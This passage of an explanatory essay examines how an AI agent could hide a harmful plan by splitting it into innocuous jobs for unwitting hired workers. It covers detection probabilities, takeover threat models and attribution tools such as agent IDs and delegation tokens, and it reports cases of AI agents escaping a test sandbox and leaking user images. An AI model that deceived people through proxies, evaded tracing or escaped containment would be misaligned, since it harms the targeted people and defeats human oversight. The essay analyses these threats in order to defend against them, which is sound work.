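| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often an errand of this kind exposes a plan. The calculation does show how much easier the mail-order plan is to hide when it is short. A plan that takes five steps and works the first time has a 90% chance of staying hidden, but an AI that needs 40 attempts has to get through 200 steps undetected. MIRI's text uses similar reasoning against trying to train an AI for some enormous task by letting it fail repeatedly, and warns that "people will notice". The same should apply to a hostile AI that keeps failing.

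A planner can divide the work into smaller jobs so that each looks more innocent. This helps only if the risk per job falls by a larger factor than the number of jobs grows. If 50 jobs each carry a 2% risk, splitting them into 200 helps only if the risk of each falls below 0.5%.

Beyond some point, splitting the plan into more jobs makes exposure more likely, because even an innocuous job carries some risk. A worker may dispute a payment, a bank may query it, or a parcel may go to the wrong address. Suppose such problems account for 0.5 percentage points of the original 2% risk per job. Even if splitting the plan into 200 jobs removed every suspicious detail, the remaining 0.5% per job would leave a 37% chance of the plan staying hidden, almost the same as before the extra splitting.

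The assumption that steps are independent may be wrong in either direction. Jobs reveal more as they accumulate, like the photographs and the list of appointments in the sealed-bid example, and an investigator who finds one can look for others from the same account. Later steps could therefore be more likely to expose the plan than early ones.

On the other hand, a single cause may keep every step hidden. If suppliers and workers generally don't look closely, a plan that goes unnoticed for its first 20 steps will probably go unnoticed for the next 20. Suppose the risk of discovery per step is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9%. The average is still 2%, but a plan with 200 steps now has a 41% chance of staying hidden instead of 2%. Almost all of that 41% comes from the 0.1% case, in which nobody is paying attention. The simple formula can therefore greatly understate the danger a long plan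 poses to the public.

To stop the plan, people also have to discover it before it is complete. The Philadelphia police took almost twelve weeks to learn where Claude's false tip had come from, but the plan in Yudkowsky's 2008 version of the scenario might be complete in a week.

### When the people involved know the secret

A different calculation applies to conspiracies whose members know what they are hiding. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer could not have stayed secret for long. Grimes assumes that any one member can expose the whole conspiracy, by accident or on purpose. If *N* people know the secret and each has a chance *p* of leaking it in a year, the chance of exposure within *t* years is:

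L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated *p* from three real scandals. The lowest estimate, about four in a million, came from the American surveillance programme PRISM. Edward Snowden exposed it after about six years, and Grimes counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as knowing about it. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% chance of exposure, and about 1,250 could keep one for ten years.

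The rate from a scandal over the FBI's forensic laboratory was 60 times higher. At that rate, only about 21 people could keep a secret for ten years at the same risk. All three estimates come from conspiracies that failed, which may make leaks seem more common than they are. Grimes tried to compensate by assuming that very large numbers of people knew.

*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed an error in the equations five weeks later. In the original version, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall over time as conspirators died, which is impossible. The mistake affected only groups whose size changes. For a single event that needs no new conspirators, the original paper had put the risk of exposure above 5% at around 650 people. The corrected figure is about 1,328 people over ten years. The main results did not change because they assumed a constant number of people.

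The formula also gives odd results for very large groups, because it caps the expected number of leaks at one per unit of time. Grimes counted in years and found that 714,000 drug company employees would take 3.17 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counted in weeks and got 45 weeks for about 887,000 employees. The larger workforce explains little of this difference. For groups of a few thousand, the choice of unit hardly matters.

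The human allies in Karnofsky's scenario fit this model. If 1,000 of them knew the truth for five years, the chance of a leak would be 2% with Grimes's lowest rate and 66% with the highest. That range is too wide to show whether such a conspiracy could last.

The mail-order scenario is different because no human knows about the deception. *N* counts only people who do, so it is zero, and the formula gives a zero risk of a leak however many people run errands for the AI. The Manhattan Project relied on the same principle on a very large scale.

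Grimes deliberately left out discovery by outsiders, so a risk of zero is less alarming than it sounds. Unwitting workers are outsiders in this sense, and they have no reason to protect the plan. Someone who mixed two strange parcels for a fee can tell friends about it, whereas a conspirator who talks may go to prison. Such workers probably talk far more often than conspirators do, but each can reveal only a fragment of the plan, and somebody else has to recognise what it means.

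A fragment of a plan can be enough to alert the police. In the German sabotage case, the trackers in two parcels of car parts seem to have done so. That shipment was only a trial run, and a more confident planner would have skipped it.

### If robots could do the work

*Contra EY* raises a further problem for an AI that wants to survive its own attack. Even a pencil depends on loggers, miners, power stations and ships, and computers depend on far more. If everyone died before machines could replace them, the power would soon fail. The essay predicts that an AI could not do without human workers for at least 30 years. It accepts that an AI indifferent to its survival would not have to wait, but argues that it would still need people for any new weapon that required experiments.

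Robots have improved since *Contra EY* described machines that could only follow set routines on a prepared course. Carmakers have tried out humanoid robots in their factories, though that is still a long way from maintaining an electricity grid. A reader commenting on the newsletter Understanding AI quotes an article's observation that few if any robots can repair power lines or replace failing servers. The reader expects this to change soon and suggests considering a ban on such robots so that computers still depend on people.

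Capable robots would weaken two protections. An AI would have less reason to keep people alive, and it could run physical experiments without human help. Failed experiments would then have fewer witnesses, so trial and error would be less likely to expose the plan. But the AI would first have to get control of the robots, and their owners might notice missing materials or work they had not ordered.

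## Tracing scattered actions back to an AI

Finding out which plan an odd errand belongs to requires connecting it to the other errands and to whoever ordered them. *Attribution* means establishing which AI agent, and which user, is behind an action. In the sealed-bid example, an investigator would have to trace a photograph of a car park, or a telephone call about a bid, back to the property company's AI agent.

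### Who holds which record

Suppose the AI agent runs on a model hosted by an AI company, posts all three jobs on one marketplace, and pays by card. Its actions leave plenty of records, but in different places.

| Holder | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | The text that went into and out of the model, with the time, session and customer account | An independent view of what happened outside the model |
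| Job marketplace | Three listings, the poster's account, messages and proof of work | The reason for the jobs |
| Payment firm | The cardholder, amounts and dates | What the workers did for the money |
| Each worker | Their own instructions and the client's display name | The other two jobs |
| Rival company | The caller's number and questions | Who wrote the script |

The AI company comes closest to having the whole plan. If the AI agent worked out all three jobs in one session, the log contains the jobs and their purpose. But it is one of a huge number of logs, and nobody at the company has a reason to open it. An AI agent may also spread a long task over several sessions or use models from several companies, in which case each log contains only part of the plan. The property company could read everything its own AI agent has stored, but it has the least interest in showing those records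 to anyone.

The marketplace RentAHuman has more information about its clients than it shows workers. Mehta and Deshkumar traced the 99 jobs that came through its programmatic channels in February to 28 accounts or access keys. Workers saw a label that described every one of those posters as human, but staff could have grouped the jobs by account. This would not always bring a plan's jobs together, because one planner can have several accounts.

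### Joining the records afterwards

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) says that investigators can already trace a single incident by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. It argues that this will not work at scale, because each case requires a separate investigation across several organisations. The paper cites a growing backlog in the American database of software flaws and a forecast that 40% of business applications will include AI agents by the end of 2026. Neither is strong evidence of how many harmful plans involve hired people. The work each case requires is a stronger reason to doubt that tracing will scale, since few police forces would seek records from an AI company, a marketplace and a payment firm over one odd telephone call.

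A break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, shows how the split in the records slows tracing. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in its test. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

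One proposed way to trace an action back to an AI is to send the AI a message that can later be found in its company's logs. Suppose the rival's clerk becomes suspicious, and the police find the script reader while the AI agent is still waiting for an answer. The police have the script reader send the agent a message containing an invented reference number, which enters the AI company's log when the agent reads it. The police then give the company the number and the few minutes in which the message arrived. The company searches its logs for that period and finds the session, the customer's account and, with luck, the other two jobs.

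In tests, such markers identified the right session almost every time when the user was not trying to avoid detection. A determined user can interfere with simple markers, so Chocron and colleagues designed a sturdier kind. Either kind works only while the AI agent is still reading messages. The police would also have to know which AI company to ask, or ask all of them.

An AI company can also start tracing actions from its own logs. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations whose websites or services its AI agents might have affected. The company said a full investigation could take months. The Philadelphia police learned the source of their false tip only because Anthropic told them, almost twelve weeks later.

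### Identifiers for AI agents

Investigators would have less to reconstruct if AI agents identified themselves as they acted. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares such an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a single plane and can be used to look up its maintenance and accident history.

The proposed ID would identify one *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. It would consist of a code for the system and a code for the instance. It could also contain or link to a description of the system, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

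These family links would be especially useful against a divided plan. In an example from the same paper, an AI agent making scam calls starts several others, perhaps hosted by different companies. The telephone company stores each caller's ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the AI companies, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the original AI agent and its user. In the sealed-bid example, even if three copies of the AI agent posted the three jobs from three accounts, the marketplace could still see that the copies had the same parent.

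An ID is useful only if people can trust it. Someone might alter it in transit, invent one and attribute it to a reputable AI company, or attach a genuine ID to a different AI agent. Chan and colleagues suggest existing remedies: encrypted connections, digital signatures, and a cryptographic link between the ID and a specific output. These would prove where the ID came from, but the information in it could still be wrong or out of date.

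*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching IDs only to selected outputs, such as purchases. Chan, Kolt and colleagues would focus on large payments and on services for contacting people, including platforms where people do paid tasks, because an AI agent that can persuade people to act has much more influence on the world. A platform could limit how much AI agents without IDs can do, rather than block them entirely.

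They recommend only limited experiments for now, and concede that in the scam-call example the police could probably find the user through internet providers, so IDs might only save time. Saving time could still matter for a plan made of errands, since the company has to submit its bid by a deadline and the police would want to act before then.

### Linking an AI agent to its user

An ID can identify an AI agent without revealing who uses it. Tracing the user also requires checking the identity of a person or company and then linking it to the agent or its actions, which Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call *identity binding* in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They compare this to number plates, which connect cars to drivers through a registry. The name need not be public, so a marketplace might learn only that a real person is responsible, while a trusted intermediary keeps the details for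 the authorities.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) describes how a user could prove their link to an AI agent. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. It uses three signed digital tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the AI agent, and the third, the delegation token, records that the user authorised the agent and for which tasks.

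The property company's delegation token might let its AI agent spend €500 on hiring people but forbid it to contact other bidders. A marketplace could enforce the spending limit automatically, but it could enforce the ban on contact only if it knew who the other bidders were. The token would still be useful evidence later, because the company could not easily deny that it had sent the AI agent or set those limits.

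An AI agent that logs in with its user's own password leaves no such evidence, because the service can identify only the user's account. IBTimes UK's *Paola Estefania de Campos De Franco Says AI Agents Should Be Hired* (2026) reports a proposal to give AI assistants separate identities, limited authority and audit trails. De Franco created the Agent Auth Protocol for this purpose, and so has a stake in the idea. Zhu and Cai find that two connection standards already in use, Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol, which RentAHuman supports, help systems work together but do not establish that a delegation is trustworthy.

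A marketplace could also check the identity of whoever posts jobs. Banks already have to check their customers, so an AI agent's use of a bank account can normally be traced to a person or company. Many other services have only a pseudonym for their users. A marketplace such as RentAHuman could require proof of identity before an account posts jobs about a private person, a home or another company's premises.

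This would stop some careless or impulsive clients, but people can lend their identities to others, as money mules lend their bank accounts. Chan, Kolt and colleagues make the same point about IDs for AI agents, comparing such lending to adults buying alcohol for minors.

### The duty to disclose an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. Exceptions include cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The provider is usually the company that developed the system, but a property company that built its own AI agent around someone else's model could also count as one.

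Under this rule, the workers in the sealed-bid example who exchange messages with the AI agent would learn that their client is software, but not which company it is working for or what its goal is. A job listing that nobody replies to is less clear, because it may not count as direct interaction.

The disclosure rule would not help the clerk at the rival company. The clerk talks only to the script reader, who is human, so the AI agent's provider has no duty to tell the clerk anything, even though an AI wrote every word of the script. By acting through a person, the AI agent therefore falls outside the rule when the deception happens.

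### The precedent of split bank deposits

American banking law already addresses people who divide one suspicious act into several ordinary ones. Banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000. If a bank knows that several deposits on the same day are by or for the same person, it must add them together, so three deposits of $4,000 count as $12,000. Dividing deposits to avoid the report, known as *structuring*, is a crime even if the money is legal.

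Banks know who their customers are, so they can tell which deposits belong together. They also report to a single government agency, which can compare reports from different banks. Job marketplaces for AI agents would need similar arrangements to notice that one client had posted related jobs under several names or on several sites.

The adding-up is harder to copy, because a photograph and a list of free appointments can't be summed the way dollars can. A marketplace could instead count how many jobs concern the same person, address or organisation within a week. In the sealed-bid example, this rule would connect the photographs and the scripted call, which both concern the rival company. It would miss the third job, the call to the auctioneer's office, unless someone knew about the auction.

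The precedent is also a warning. In 2017, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that the IRS had enforced the structuring laws mainly against people whose money was legal. A shopkeeper, for example, may make frequent small deposits for ordinary reasons. In 2019, Congress restricted the IRS's power to seize money under these laws.

AI companies can also look for patterns across conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) describes a system for this. A model summarises each conversation without private details, and the system groups similar summaries. To protect people's privacy, it discards groups that are too small, then gives analysts a description of each remaining group. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules.

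Clio would probably not find the sealed-bid plan. Its method works best when many accounts do the same thing, but the property company's AI agent does three different things once each. A group of three conversations would also be too small to show to analysts. To find such a plan, an AI company would have to group the work by client or by target, which would reveal more about individual users.

### How many alarms would be false

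Harmful jobs are probably rare, and this makes even an accurate screening rule produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a marketplace handles a million jobs and 100 of them belong to harmful plans. A rule catches all 100 but also wrongly flags 0.33% of the rest:

false alarms = 0.0033 × 999,900 ≈ 3,300

share of flags that are right = 100 / (100 + 3,300) ≈ 3%

The 0.33% figure comes from Mehta and Deshkumar's test of seven screening rules, which wrongly flagged one of 303 jobs. Only 252 of those jobs were harmless, so the false alarm rate among harmless jobs was 0.4%, which would mean almost 4,000 false alarms. The true rate could also be much higher, since this estimate is based on a single error. Assuming that the rules would catch all 100 is optimistic too, because a well-divided plan may contain no suspicious job.

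| Harmless jobs wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.33% | 3,300 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

A rule can be useful even if only 3% of the jobs it flags are harmful, because it narrows the search from one harmful job in 10,000 to one in 34. Spending ten minutes on each of the 3,400 flagged jobs would take about 570 hours, or 14 weeks for one full-time employee, which a large marketplace could afford. But automatically suspending every flagged account could punish 33 lawful clients for each harmful job stopped, so it is better to respond to a flag by asking the client a question than by accusing anyone.

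Searching for suspicious combinations of jobs makes false alarms a bigger problem unless the marketplace knows which jobs belong together. A million jobs form about 500 billion possible pairs, so a program that wrongly flagged only one pair in a billion would still raise 500 false alarms. If the jobs came from 100,000 clients with ten jobs each, and the program compared only jobs from the same client, it would check 4.5 million pairs. An error rate of one in 10,000 would then produce only 450 false alarms. Reliable identifiers would therefore make it practical to search for combinations before a crime, as well as help investigators afterward.

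### What is in use in 2026

The older parts of this machinery work today, and the parts designed for AI agents are mostly new or untested.

| Mechanism | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies' logs of hosted models | In use |
| Identity checks at banks | In use, and required by law |
| A link between an AI agent and a human operator on RentAHuman | Available but optional |
| The duty to disclose an AI under Article 50 | In force in the EU since August |
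| Analysis across conversations | In use at Anthropic |
| IDs that work across services and show parent and child AI agents | At an early stage |
| Delegation tokens for AI agents | At an early stage, though the login standards beneath them are widespread |
| Searching logs for a planted marker | Tested by researchers |

In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether digital identities, instance identifiers and auditable permissions for AI agents would be practical at scale. Nine months later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature. Progress has been slow partly because early adopters gain little from an ID until other services recognise it.

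Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) describes two new hotlines that let AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other AI agents. The hotlines might help when one AI agent passes part of a plan to another. But the property company's AI agent deals only with people, so there would be no second AI agent to report it.

### Privacy and records that nobody can link

Linking actions to an AI's user exposes lawful users as well as harmful plans. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that the times and details of an AI agent's activities could identify its user even without a name. A database that connects IDs to accounts would attract thieves, and a government could demand it to find its critics. Companies might use the records to rank customers and refuse service to people who had done nothing wrong. If someone used another person's ID, investigators might accuse the ID's owner, who might lack the money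 or expertise to show that the system had failed.

Identity checks would be a minor expense for a property company but could keep out clients with good reason to want privacy. Someone hiding from a violent former partner, for example, might want to have a stranger collect a parcel without creating another record of their address. A marketplace could reduce this problem by requiring strict checks only for jobs that involve watching, contacting or impersonating someone else.

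Deleting such links can also prevent a company from tracing leaked data back to the users it came from. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed 53 instances in which its AI agents had posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites, at addresses that were not publicly listed. The images came from users who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their data. OpenAI removes account details from such data and then filters out names, contact details and account numbers. The company said it could not link the images back to user accounts (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*).

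OpenAI knew that its own AI agents had posted the images, so it had solved the usual problem of attribution. It worked with the hosting sites to remove most of the images, but it could not identify the people whose images they were, and presumably could not warn them. Removing the account details had been a sensible protection, but people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that such data might still contain personal details. An intermediary like the one Chan and colleagues propose in their 2025 paper might avoid this dilemma by storing the links between images and accounts separately and releasing them only in an emergency, though the intermediary would itself need protection.

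Anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it on their own computer, where no outside company logs the prompts. Chocron and colleagues leave this case out of their method. They argue that most capable AI agents, including those used by criminals, rely on hosted models, and mention a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on about thirty targets.

That argument is weaker for errands. Breaking into thirty organisations may require one of the best models, but posting three short jobs and comparing the answers does not. Even so, the marketplace, the payment firm and the workers would have the same records whichever model the AI agent used. Chan, Kolt and colleagues also suggest an automatic service that would give IDs to privately run AI agents, much as Let's Encrypt gives security certificates to websites. Users would have a reason to request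 an ID if marketplaces limited clients without one.

### What workers could do with more information

Workers might stop some plans before anyone has to trace them. In the sealed-bid example, the most useful fact for the script reader is the client's verified name. The script is written as if it came from the auctioneer, but the client is a property company. The script reader could notice the mismatch without knowing about the other jobs or AI.

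A name would help the photographer less, since a property company might have many reasons to want pictures of a car park. The photographer would need to know the purpose, and might not notice if the planner lied about it. A marketplace can check a client's identity in advance, but usually not what the client intends to do with a photograph.

Asking clients for their purpose would still have some value, because a false answer would be evidence of deception and could help a court establish who was liable. Honest clients with secrets could give their reasons to the marketplace's staff instead of the worker. A company preparing an unannounced product could then hire a photographer without revealing the product.

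Workers also need a way to raise doubts. If the photographer reported being uneasy about watching someone's car, a marketplace employee could use the client's ID to find the other two jobs. The employee would see a scripted call to the same company and could ask the auctioneer whether it had ordered the call. Better still, the marketplace could require written permission from any organisation that a worker is asked to speak for. The auctioneer would have refused, so the script reader would never have seen the job.
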